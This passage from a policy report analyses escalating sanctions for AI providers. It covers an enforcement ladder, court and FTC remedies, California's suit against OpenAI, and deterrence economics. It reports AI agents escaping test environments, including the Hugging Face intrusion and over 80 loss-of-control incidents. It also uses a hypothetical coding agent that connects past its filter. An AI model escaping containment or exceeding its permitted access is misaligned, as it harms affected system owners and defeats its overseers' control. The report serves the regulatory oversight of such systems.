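| 3. Targeted limit | Proof that the agent can get past its filter, or no records after 7 days | The agent loses internet access for affected customers within 24 hours; the limit lapses after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with reasons | Access returns customer by customer after outside tests |
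| 4. Suspension | A stray session despite the limit, or deliberate alteration of logs by the provider | The provider takes no new customers; existing ones stop using the agent within 14 days | Return to step 3 after an outside test of the corrected agent |
| 5. Withdrawal | No working correction within 90 days of suspension, or a second suspension within a year | The agent leaves the market; essential customers get up to 180 days to switch | A new application |

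The regulator should apply each step to the company at fault. If the bank loosened the address list, the bank should lose access, and the provider's other customers should keep theirs.

More severe cases should start at a higher step. Cases that score 1 or 2 on the earlier severity scale could start at step 1, those that score 3 at step 2, and those that score 4 or more at step 3. A materially false statement to the regulator should move the case up one step, as it would have at Cruise, even if the original breach was trivial. Contesting a finding should not count against a provider that meets the deadlines.

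The 30-day test at step 1 is fairly demanding for this agent. If it still strayed ten times a month on average, it would have a clean month by chance only about once in 22,000 months. A regulator that closes a case should be able to reopen it on the same grounds the Commission can, including a later update to the model.

### Is a ladder too slow?

Suppose the regulator sends a notice on 1 March, the agent makes another stray connection on 16 March, and the investigation takes the full 30 days. The limit then takes effect on 16 April, 46 days after the notice. By then the agent has probably made about fifteen more stray connections. That may be tolerable for harmless downloads. But Virkkunen warns in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce tools for exploiting software flaws within minutes or hours, which is too fast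 for a 46-day procedure to contain.

Regulators should separate containment from the ladder. California does this with emergency geofencing. When local officials declare an area off limits, a manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and the DMV can decide later whether to sanction the company. Similarly, the regulator could cut the coding agent's internet access overnight at any step and use the ladder to decide what the provider must do next.

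A ladder may also be faster than it looks, because warning signs often precede serious breaches. If a regulator had received OpenAI's three early warnings of the Hugging Face intrusion and applied the ladder above, it would have sent a notice in late May and opened an investigation by 27 June. The compromised server would have justified taking the tests offline on 5 July, six days before the intrusion. But no regulator knew about the warnings, so in this case late reporting was a bigger obstacle than slow escalation.

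The objection does hold where the first breach could be catastrophic. Raising the response step by step works only if the regulator can respond more strongly to a later breach, and after a catastrophe it may not get that chance. For such systems, the regulator needs safeguards that work before anyone has proved a breach, such as tests before release and automatic shutoffs.

### Would anyone withdraw a widely used model?

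Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depends on a heavy sanction at the top, but a provider will ignore the threat if it expects the regulator never to carry it out. Suppose the stray sessions cause $2 million of damage a month. Keeping the agent offline for a month costs customers $1.5 million, as in the earlier example, which is less than the damage it prevents, so the provider should take that threat seriously. Suppose also that withdrawing the product costs customers $9 million. If the provider could correct the fault within a month, withdrawal prevents only $2 million of damage, so the provider has reason to doubt that the regulator would go through with it.

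Governments have nevertheless cut off popular AI products. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. Cornelißen also points to US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as evidence that a model can quickly become unavailable. He considers an EU recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

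These cases make a temporary block credible, but they are weaker evidence for permanent withdrawal. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy acted, and few hospitals or banks had built their systems around it. Even the US Department of Defense, which wanted to stop using Claude, gave itself 180 days to remove it.

A regulator can make its most severe sanctions, such as withdrawal, more credible by making them less disruptive for customers. It can require fallbacks, let customers return to an older version, or stop sales to new customers while existing customers keep their access. A ban on new sales puts most of the burden on the provider, so the regulator has less reason to hesitate. Competing suppliers also make a threat of withdrawal more convincing, because customers could switch to them. Virkkunen, according to TVN24, wants Europe to build its own models so that it doesn't depend on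 American and Chinese ones, which could give regulators such an alternative. If customers have nowhere else to go, the regulator is better off threatening a fine or a narrower restriction that it would actually impose.

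## What courts and agencies can order

Some of the more severe steps on an enforcement ladder need a court, and others need an agency with the right legal power. Fines and withdrawal are the best-known remedies, but several others serve different purposes.

### What each remedy is for

| Remedy | What it is meant to achieve | In the coding-agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop a practice or require a precaution | The provider must keep the address filter on for every customer |
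| Civil penalty | Punish the company and deter others; the state keeps the money | The provider pays $2,500 for each stray session |
| Compensation | Repay those who suffered harm | A website owner recovers the $20,000 it spent on repairs |
| Surrender of profits | Leave the company no better off for the breach | The provider gives up what it earned by selling the agent with the filter off |
| Deletion | Take away data the company should not have, or models it built with that data | The provider erases files the agent copied and any model it trained on them |
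| Ban on a use | Keep a system out of settings where it does harm | The bank may not run the agent on live payment systems for five years |
| Escrow | Make sure the money is there if the authority needs it | The provider deposits $5 million with an independent bank |
| Suspended penalty | Give the company something definite to lose | The provider forfeits the deposit if the agent strays again |

One remedy is rarely enough. Suppose the provider saved $3 million by not testing its filter, and the stray sessions cost website owners $200,000. Compensation alone would leave the provider $2.8 million ahead, and a penalty alone would pay the website owners nothing.

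### California's suit against OpenAI

California is seeking several of these remedies in its case against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive people, even if the company didn't intend to. This makes the claim easier to prove than a criminal charge that requires proof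 of a state of mind.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state contends that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society. The outcome of this claim is harder to predict because courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts have read it broadly, and in 2017 an appeal court held former makers of lead paint responsible for the cost of making old houses safe. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the sale of opioids. Lead paint was in a great many houses, but most of the harm in the OpenAI case has so far fallen on a few organisations, so California has to rely heavily on possible future harm.

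OpenAI has published some of the facts, including the escape, the intrusion at Hugging Face and the warnings its staff failed to act on. The dispute is mainly about what the company knew and whether it broke the law, and no court has found any of the state's allegations to be true. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports two more accusations, that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation and that it discouraged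 employees from speaking up about safety.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that there were 80 attacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His main objection was that every major laboratory has the same problem. This doesn't rebut the claim about misleading statements, but it is a stronger argument against the nuisance claim. If the whole industry runs such tests to find dangerous abilities before release,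 the court must weigh their social value, though it can also decide that the whole industry has been careless.

The state wants an injunction, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR also mentions damages, but the complaint's title does not, and neither does IBTimes UK's list of the requests. Hugging Face may therefore have to bring its own claim if it wants compensation. People who say ChatGPT harmed them are already suing. Reuters reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026.

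The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, $3.5 million if it counted 700 attacking agents, and $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's individual marketing communications, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT that also names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

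No court appears to have ruled yet on California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta wrote about the case in his newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no decision.

### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is at an earlier stage. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed an industry-wide investigation, and on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed person familiar with the investigation who said each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The same person said the agency also plans to make top executives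 testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials suggests one possible theory, because the FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and can compare what the companies promised with what they did. But the FTC is not accusing the companies of anything by demanding documents.

In most cases, the FTC can't fine a company the first time it breaks that general ban. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer use its usual court procedure to recover consumers' money. A first case therefore often ends in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts a set of duties, typically for twenty years, without admitting wrongdoing. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

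### Breaking an earlier order

Facebook accepted a consent order in 2012 after the FTC alleged that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The order prohibited further misstatements and required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue.

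Facebook also took on new duties under a second twenty-year order. It had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certification. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left the company's business model intact and failed to hold its executives accountable. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then part of Meta, of breaking the second order too, which Meta disputed.

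Twitter's first order came in 2011, after hackers twice gained administrative control of the service, and prohibited misleading statements about security and privacy. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people supplied them. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about 3 percent of its previous year's revenue. The company also had to stop profiting from the data, tell users what it had done, offer security checks that didn't need a phone number, and limit employees' access to personal data.

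Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, paid no penalty in its second FTC case. The first had led to a 2010 order, after allegations that its pharmacies had thrown prescription labels and job applications into open bins. In 2023, when the company was bankrupt, the FTC alleged that it had broken this order by failing to check its suppliers' data security. The FTC also brought a new charge over Rite Aid's use of facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led staff to search an eleven-year-old girl.

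The FTC's settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. These remedies are closer to what an AI regulator needs than a fine would have been, because the FTC could stop the harmful use even though the company had no money to pay. But Rite Aid was a deployer, so the ban didn't stop its suppliers from selling similar systems to other shops.

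The Facebook and Twitter cases also show how long a second breach can last under an order. Twitter misused its users' details for about six years while subject to outside assessment. The order made the eventual penalty possible, but someone still had to discover the breach.

### ZTE and the suspended export ban

A suspended penalty took effect in the US Commerce Department's case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea without permission and misled investigators. It paid $892 million, and the department suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year ban on American exports to the company on the condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

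ZTE had told the department that it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. It dismissed the four, but later admitted that it had not reprimanded the others or reduced their bonuses as promised. In April 2018 the department activated the export ban. The false statements about discipline were sufficient grounds for the ban, so the department didn't have to prove the illegal shipments again.

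ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within weeks of the ban it announced that its main business had stopped. This made the ban a strong sanction but hard to keep in place. In May, President Trump said that too many jobs in China were at stake and that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business. ZTE reached a new settlement in June, and the ban ended on 13 July, after about three months. The Senate voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

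The second settlement gave the department more control. ZTE paid another $1 billion and deposited $400 million in escrow at an American bank, so the government would not have to collect the money from a foreign company after another breach. ZTE also replaced its board and senior management, and had to pay for ten years for an outside compliance coordinator whom the department chose. A new suspended export ban covers the same ten years.

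Two features of this case carry over to AI. The sanction was ready before ZTE's second breach, so the Commerce Department could act within weeks of the company's admission. A false statement was also enough to trigger the sanction, and that is much easier to prove than whether a safeguard is adequate. The export ban is harder to copy because the department controlled supplies that ZTE couldn't get elsewhere, whereas California has no comparable control over OpenAI's chips or data centres. A federal government might have more control over domestic providers.

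### Does deletion reach derived models?

Lawyers sometimes call the deletion of models "algorithmic disgorgement", because the company has to give up what it built with data it shouldn't have had. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of using customers' pictures for facial recognition without proper consent. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models it had developed "in whole or in part" with those pictures. Without this requirement, a company could delete the pictures and keep most of what it had gained from them.

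Suppose the coding agent copied a website's private code and the provider used it to train the June model. Everalbum's wording would cover the June model, and probably also a September model that started from its weights. It is less clear whether the wording would cover a separate model trained only on the June model's answers. None of the private code went into that model's training directly, but the answers may have passed on some of what the June model learned from the code. An order should say whether it covers such models, because a court might not read general wording to include them.

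Proportionality is a bigger problem for large models than it was for Everalbum or Rite Aid. If the private code made up a millionth of the training data and a new training run costs $100 million, deleting the model would cost the provider far more than it gained from the code. A court might reasonably order compensation and surrender of profits instead. The provider could also try to remove what the model had learned from the code without fully retraining it, but someone would have to check that this worked.

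Deletion is a poor remedy for breaches that don't involve unlawful data. In October 2024 the privacy advocacy group EPIC asked the FTC to seek the deletion or destruction of "biased, discriminatory, or improperly obtained data and AI models" (*In re OpenAI*, 2024). This was only a request, and it went well beyond improperly obtained data. In the Hugging Face case, deleting the copied repositories would not change how the agents behave. Destroying the internal research model might remove a danger, but it would also destroy evidence, and outside investigators had already been unable to run that model. A court that orders deletion should first require a sealed copy for investigators, unless keeping one is itself too risky.

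### Can a court specify adequate safeguards?

According to Reuters, Bonta wants a court order that ensures OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. A company can't comply with such an order unless somebody defines "safely". The FTC faced this problem after it ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw the order out because it didn't tell LabMD to stop doing anything specific. To enforce it, a court would have had to decide what was reasonable each time the FTC alleged a breach.

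A judge in OpenAI's case could start from the failures already on record. An order might require OpenAI to keep test agents off the public internet, to have a named person stop the test within an hour of an alert that an agent has connected, and to tell the owner of any affected system within 72 hours of linking its test to that system. A court could enforce each of these requirements without deciding how to build a secure test environment.

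The first requirement specifies an outcome, so it won't go out of date. OpenAI also couldn't excuse a breach by pointing to a flaw in somebody else's software, as it could if the order only required a certain type of firewall. But the court learns that a safeguard is inadequate only after an agent escapes. Requiring a method, such as having outsiders try to break out before each major test, lets somebody check the safeguards in advance, but the method may become useless as models improve. The order could therefore include both requirements and let either side ask the judge to update the methods on a set date each year.

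Judges can require OpenAI to submit a plan, hear criticism of it from the state's experts and make the final version binding, so they don't have to design the methods themselves. This works better for computer security, where experts agree on many of the basic precautions, than for a problem such as deception by a model. If nobody knows a reliable way to prevent a behaviour, a court can still ban the uses in which it would cause serious harm.

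### Remedies for the coding agent

Suspended penalties and escrow look more useful than another lump-sum fine against a provider that can afford large fines. Both let the provider stay on the market while it corrects the fault. The event that triggers payment must be one that an outsider can establish quickly. For the coding agent, it could be a connection to an unlisted address that appears in two companies' logs, or a materially false statement to the regulator.

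A forfeit can also be too large to be a credible threat. ZTE's ban was so severe that the government soon lifted it, so the provider might doubt that a regulator would take the whole $5 million deposit over one harmless download. If the provider instead lost $100,000 per stray session, ten sessions a month would use up the deposit in five months. The provider could respond by looking less hard for stray sessions, so the order should halve the amount for sessions the provider reports itself and require it to keep searching.

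Compensating the website owners would be more difficult. They may never notice the agent's visits, and many would lose too little to justify a lawsuit. In the lead-paint case, the trial court ordered the companies to pay into a fund for repairs instead of making each homeowner prove a loss. A similar fund could pay to notify website owners and clean up their systems.

The FTC also uses "suspended judgment" in a different sense. In a case against FBA Machine, which allegedly promised customers large incomes from AI-run online shops, it obtained a $15.7 million judgment and a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, notes that the agency suspended part of the judgment because the defendants couldn't pay all of it. Such a suspension usually ends if the defendants lied about their finances. The suspension does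 little to deter another breach, unlike the money ZTE stood to lose.

### Do orders last when policy changes?

Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, was under an FTC order for only about a year. The tool could write customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that this helped users deceive shoppers. It also alleged that the tool added details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. The commissioners approved the case by a vote of three to two, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

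On 22 December 2025, with a different majority, the FTC set the order aside. It gave three main reasons:

1. The complaint did not show that Rytr had helped others to deceive in a way the law prohibits. It did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it illegally.
2. The complaint did not contain enough facts to show that the tool had caused substantial harm to consumers or was likely to. It didn't even allege that anyone had published the reviews.
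3. Without a violation, the order did the public no good and placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's executive order of January 2025 and his AI Action Plan.

The plan had directed the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, a law firm analysis, describes the withdrawal as the first action under that instruction and notes that the FTC seldom reopens an order unless the company asks. Both remaining commissioners voted for the withdrawal. One of them, Chairman Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case in 2024.

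The first two reasons are legal objections that Ferguson had raised before the policy changed. Makers of general-purpose tools need some protection from liability for everything their customers do. But the FTC's objection that nobody had shown that the reviews were published is less convincing when the tool produced so many, since people rarely generate thousands of product reviews without meaning to publish them.

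The reasoning wouldn't protect OpenAI much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and no customer misused them. It could help the coding agent's provider if the bank had loosened the address list, since the FTC would have to show that the provider knew or should have known. DiResta says the FTC now does less to police what AI tools can do but still acts against false claims about them. That makes a case about OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety promises more likely than an attempt to restrict their models directly.

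The FTC could drop the Rytr order without going to court because the agency had issued the order itself. If a judge has issued an injunction, the agency has to go back to court to change it. Facebook's 2019 settlement had this protection, since a federal judge approved it in 2020. But court approval can't make a later administration enforce an order, and an agency that has lost interest may stop looking for breaches.

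State cases give some protection against a change in federal policy. California doesn't need the FTC's permission to sue OpenAI or to enforce an injunction. Mintz reports that an executive order of December 2025 pushes federal agencies to limit state AI laws, but California is relying on general consumer and nuisance law, which would probably be harder to override. State policy can also change, for example under a new attorney general. An order is more likely to be enforced after such a change if people outside the government, such as the owners of affected websites, can also ask the court to enforce it.

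## How much inspection and penalty it takes to deter a second breach

Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking one FTC order, and four years later the agency accused it of breaking the next one. A company that has paid for one breach may still find a second worthwhile, depending on what it would gain, how likely anyone is to notice and what the consequences would be.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking the law as a choice that people make when it pays. Let *p* be the probability that an authority detects a breach, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from the breach. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply if

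*pF* ≥ *g*.

Suppose that testing the coding agent's address filter properly costs the provider $10,000 a month. If the provider skips the tests, the regulator has a 5 percent chance each month of noticing, and the fine is $40,000. The expected fine is $2,000 a month, so the provider saves money by skipping the tests. To remove that saving, the regulator would have to raise the fine to $200,000 or the detection rate to 25 percent.

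Legislators often cap fines well below the amount needed to deter a second breach, and thorough inspection is expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a data protection example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots 80 percent of the faults in those it checks. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and about a 69 percent chance over three. The 69 percent figure assumes that the audits are independent, but a method that misses a fault one year may miss it again the next.

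The paper recommends improving detection rather than adding auditors, for instance through automated checks that cost almost nothing to repeat. One such check would be a program that scans the records of every connection the coding agent makes, as long as those records are complete.

### Why a bigger fine can lead to fewer inspections

Regulators also respond to incentives. In an inspection game, a provider decides whether to breach its terms and a regulator decides whether to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2,000 and always reveals a breach, and finding one is worth $20,000 to the regulator. If the provider always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the provider would then start breaching its terms by skipping tests, so in equilibrium both act unpredictably.

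When the fine is $40,000 and the regulator inspects 25 percent of the time, the expected fine equals the $10,000 the provider saves by breaching, so the provider has no reason to prefer breaching or complying. The regulator has no reason to prefer inspecting or not inspecting when the provider breaches 10 percent of the time. If legislators double the fine to $80,000, the regulator needs to inspect only 12.5 percent of the time, but the provider still breaches 10 percent of the time.

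*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies such games to AI oversight, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts, so higher fines probably help somewhat. Legislators can also avoid the paradox by setting a minimum inspection rate, or make inspection cheaper. If scanning the logs cut the regulator's inspection cost from $2,000 to $200, the provider's breach rate in this game would fall from 10 to 1 percent.

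A company caught breaching its terms may lose more than the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Unlearning can make the model perform worse, so the company is tempted to do too little of it. If the auditor finds out, the company pays the fine and must also accept the loss of performance it tried to avoid.

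### Harrington's two groups

In *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox*, Heyes and Rickman describe a puzzle in American environmental regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued violators, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time.

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, modelled a regulator that sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the first group face rare inspections and low fines. If the regulator catches one in breach, it moves that firm to a second group with more inspections and heavier fines. The firm then has to comply to return to the first group. Firms in the first group therefore have a reason to comply even if the first fine is trivial.

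In the coding-agent example, suppose the regulator responds to a breach with the $40,000 fine and a restriction that costs the provider *K* thousand dollars a month for *T* months. Compliance now pays if

0.05(40 + *KT*) ≥ 10,

so *KT* must be at least 160. A restriction that costs $20,000 a month for eight months would be just enough. A provider that always skips the tests would save $200,000 in the 20 months it takes, on average, for the regulator to notice. It would then lose the same amount through the fine and the restriction.

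The length of restriction needed is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Months needed at $20,000 a month |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The fine doubles to $80,000 | 6 |
| The detection rate doubles to 10 percent | 3 |
| The cost of testing doubles to $20,000 | 18 |
| A provider that does test still faces a 1 percent monthly risk of the same response | 10.5 |

The last row matters for AI because a careful provider's agent may still breach its terms. The threat of punishment then encourages testing only to the extent that testing lowers the provider's risk of being punished. If careful and careless providers faced the same risk, no penalty would give either a reason to test.

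The example also assumes that the provider is neutral about risk, that it cannot hide the breach and that the regulator always follows through. It ignores discounting, so a loss eight months away counts as much as one today. Deterring a provider that discounts the future by 1 percent a month would take nine months of restriction, and deterring one that urgently needs cash and discounts by 5 percent a month would take eleven.

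A restriction that fails to prevent a first breach can still prevent a second. If *KT* were only 100, the provider would skip the tests while in the first group. In the second group, a 25 percent detection rate would be enough to make it comply, even with the original fine. The regulator can sustain that rate if the second group is small. With 95 providers in the first group and 5 in the second, it would need about six inspections a month, compared with 25 if it inspected all 100 at the higher rate.

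Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs. An AI regulator would rarely know how much a provider saves by cutting back on tests, so it should allow a margin for error when setting inspections and penalties.

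People may also respond less precisely than the model assumes. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two such groups in a laboratory. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, which they attribute to bounded rationality, meaning that people only approximate the best choice. Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently. They argue that the agency tolerates some breaches in return for more compliance elsewhere, so a high compliance rate alone doesn't prove that Harrington's mechanism is at work.

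### Evidence from air pollution

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of US Clean Air Act enforcement, provides the best evidence on escalating penalties. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated breaches "high priority violators". A plant can leave this category only by resolving all its outstanding violations.

One Texas oil refinery entered the category in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it would have been before the refinery entered the category. The refinery left the category in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

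In the working-paper version, Blundell and colleagues describe their data, which cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. The averages for each quarter were:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

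These averages can't show whether escalation works, because the worst plants are the most likely to be in the last column. So the researchers built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in pollution control. They used the timing of actual investments to estimate how much plants wanted to avoid investment, fines and the high-priority label, then simulated what plants would do under different fines.

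If all violators faced the same fines, and total fines stayed constant, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Escalating more steeply than the EPA already did would bring only a moderate further benefit.

These results strongly support some escalation, but the exact percentages are less certain. They come from simulations, since nobody abolished escalation in practice. The model assumes that plants correctly anticipate what regulators will do, and the simulations change the fines but not the inspection policy. Detailed pollution data were also missing for most observations.

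The estimates also suggest that the rule for leaving the category matters a great deal. In the simpler version of the model, being in the category was equivalent to a $10,900 fine each quarter, apart from any actual fines, while an investment was equivalent to a $480,000 fine. Adding the average actual fine brings the quarterly cost to about $19,000, so a plant would need to expect more than six years in the category for investing to be worthwhile. Plants that didn't invest stayed in the category, whereas a restriction that expired after eight months would probably have achieved little.

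AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch than the EPA does, which should make frequent inspection easier. But for many deployment terms, they have no equivalent of the sensors that measure emissions in a chimney, and a provider can change its product overnight.

### Is the EU's 3 percent cap enough?

The maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for most large providers, or about eleven days' sales. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the provider expects a 20 percent chance of detection, even the maximum fine deters only breaches that would gain it less than €120 million.

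Suppose a new model would earn this provider €100 million in profit a week. The provider would gain €200 million by skipping a two-week safety test, so the breach would be profitable. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would not deter the provider from skipping a test longer than six weeks.

Fast growth weakens the cap further, because the European Commission's text bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a provider's sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 percent of its current turnover. Small providers face a much larger maximum fine relative to their sales. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 30 percent of annual sales for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

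For the largest providers, the Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore a stronger deterrent than its power to fine. Six weeks off the market would cost the provider in the example as much as the maximum fine, and each further week would add €100 million.

### What counts as one violation in California?

Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* lists a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. If the court in the OpenAI case counted only the 80 incidents, the penalty would be at most $200,000, less than OpenAI's estimate of what a single day of reviewing its own records cost.

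Suppose OpenAI could save $10 million by skipping a precaution and expected a 50 percent chance of having to pay a penalty. To offset that saving, the penalty would have to be $20 million, which requires 4,000 violations by each defendant. The legislature has fixed the amount per violation, so whether the penalty deters depends largely on the number of violations.

Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* reports that the trial court in the case over pelvic mesh implants found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. The court imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, nearly $344 million in all. In the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, business groups argued that the court should count the consumers a company advertised to, not its communications. The appeal court took about $42 million off the total because nobody could prove what sales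 staff had said in thousands of conversations. An enforcer that wants to count each of an AI agent's sessions as a separate violation will need evidence of what happened in each one.

The unit a court counts also affects which behaviour the penalty discourages. If it counts escapes, each further escape costs the two defendants $5,000 between them, but if it counts misleading statements, a further escape may cost them nothing. Counting days gives the company a reason to end a breach quickly.

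Judges have some discretion over the amount within the cap. The statute, as quoted in *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017), requires them to consider the number of violations and how serious, persistent and prolonged the misconduct was.

A company that breaks a court order faces a higher penalty per violation. Under the False Advertising Law, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5* sets a maximum of $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The Unfair Competition Law has a similar provision. But a single violation that continued for a year would cost the company at most $2.19 million, far less than a suspended penalty could.

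### Competitive gains and harm no company can pay for

Competition can make a breach worth much more to a provider than the money it saves on testing. A provider that skips a two-month safety test may keep customers it would otherwise have lost permanently to a competitor, and a fine two years later doesn't undo that advantage.

Surrender of profits, which California is seeking from OpenAI, helps less than one might expect. A company surrenders its gain only if it is caught, so the condition becomes

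*p*(*F* + *g*) ≥ *g*.

Making a company surrender its profits from a breach lowers the fine needed to deter it. With a 5 percent detection rate, the required fine falls only from 20 times the gain to 19 times. At 50 percent, it falls from twice the gain to an amount equal to the gain. Surrender of profits is therefore most useful where detection is already good. A cap on growth reduces the competitive gain more directly, because the company can't use the breach to win customers while the cap lasts. Regulators should also inspect competitors at similar rates, so that a provider has less reason to fear losing the market by being honest.

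Penalties also fail when a company can't pay them. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, however large the fine. Economists call such companies "judgment-proof". If breaches are detected 10 percent of the time, the start-up's expected loss is at most $5 million, so no fine can deter it from a breach that gains it more than that. A long restriction won't help much either if the start-up expects to be bankrupt before the restriction ends.

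Even the largest providers may be unable to pay the damages if a system causes catastrophic harm. Legislators can require insurance or a deposit before deployment, which puts more money at stake. An insurer may also demand precautions, though it will probably cap its payout. Regulators have to rely on prevention for harm above that cap.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Heavy penalties can leave a regulator with less information, because a provider that discovers a stray session may not report it, or may stop looking for others.

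Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how leniency can solve part of this problem without weakening deterrence. Suppose the penalty for a stray session is $100,000 and the regulator would find 20 percent of the sessions by itself. A provider that stays silent expects to pay $20,000 per session. If the regulator charges just under that amount for each session the provider reports, reporting is slightly better for the provider. A breach still costs the provider almost as much on average, but the regulator saves the cost of an investigation and the affected website owner finds out sooner.

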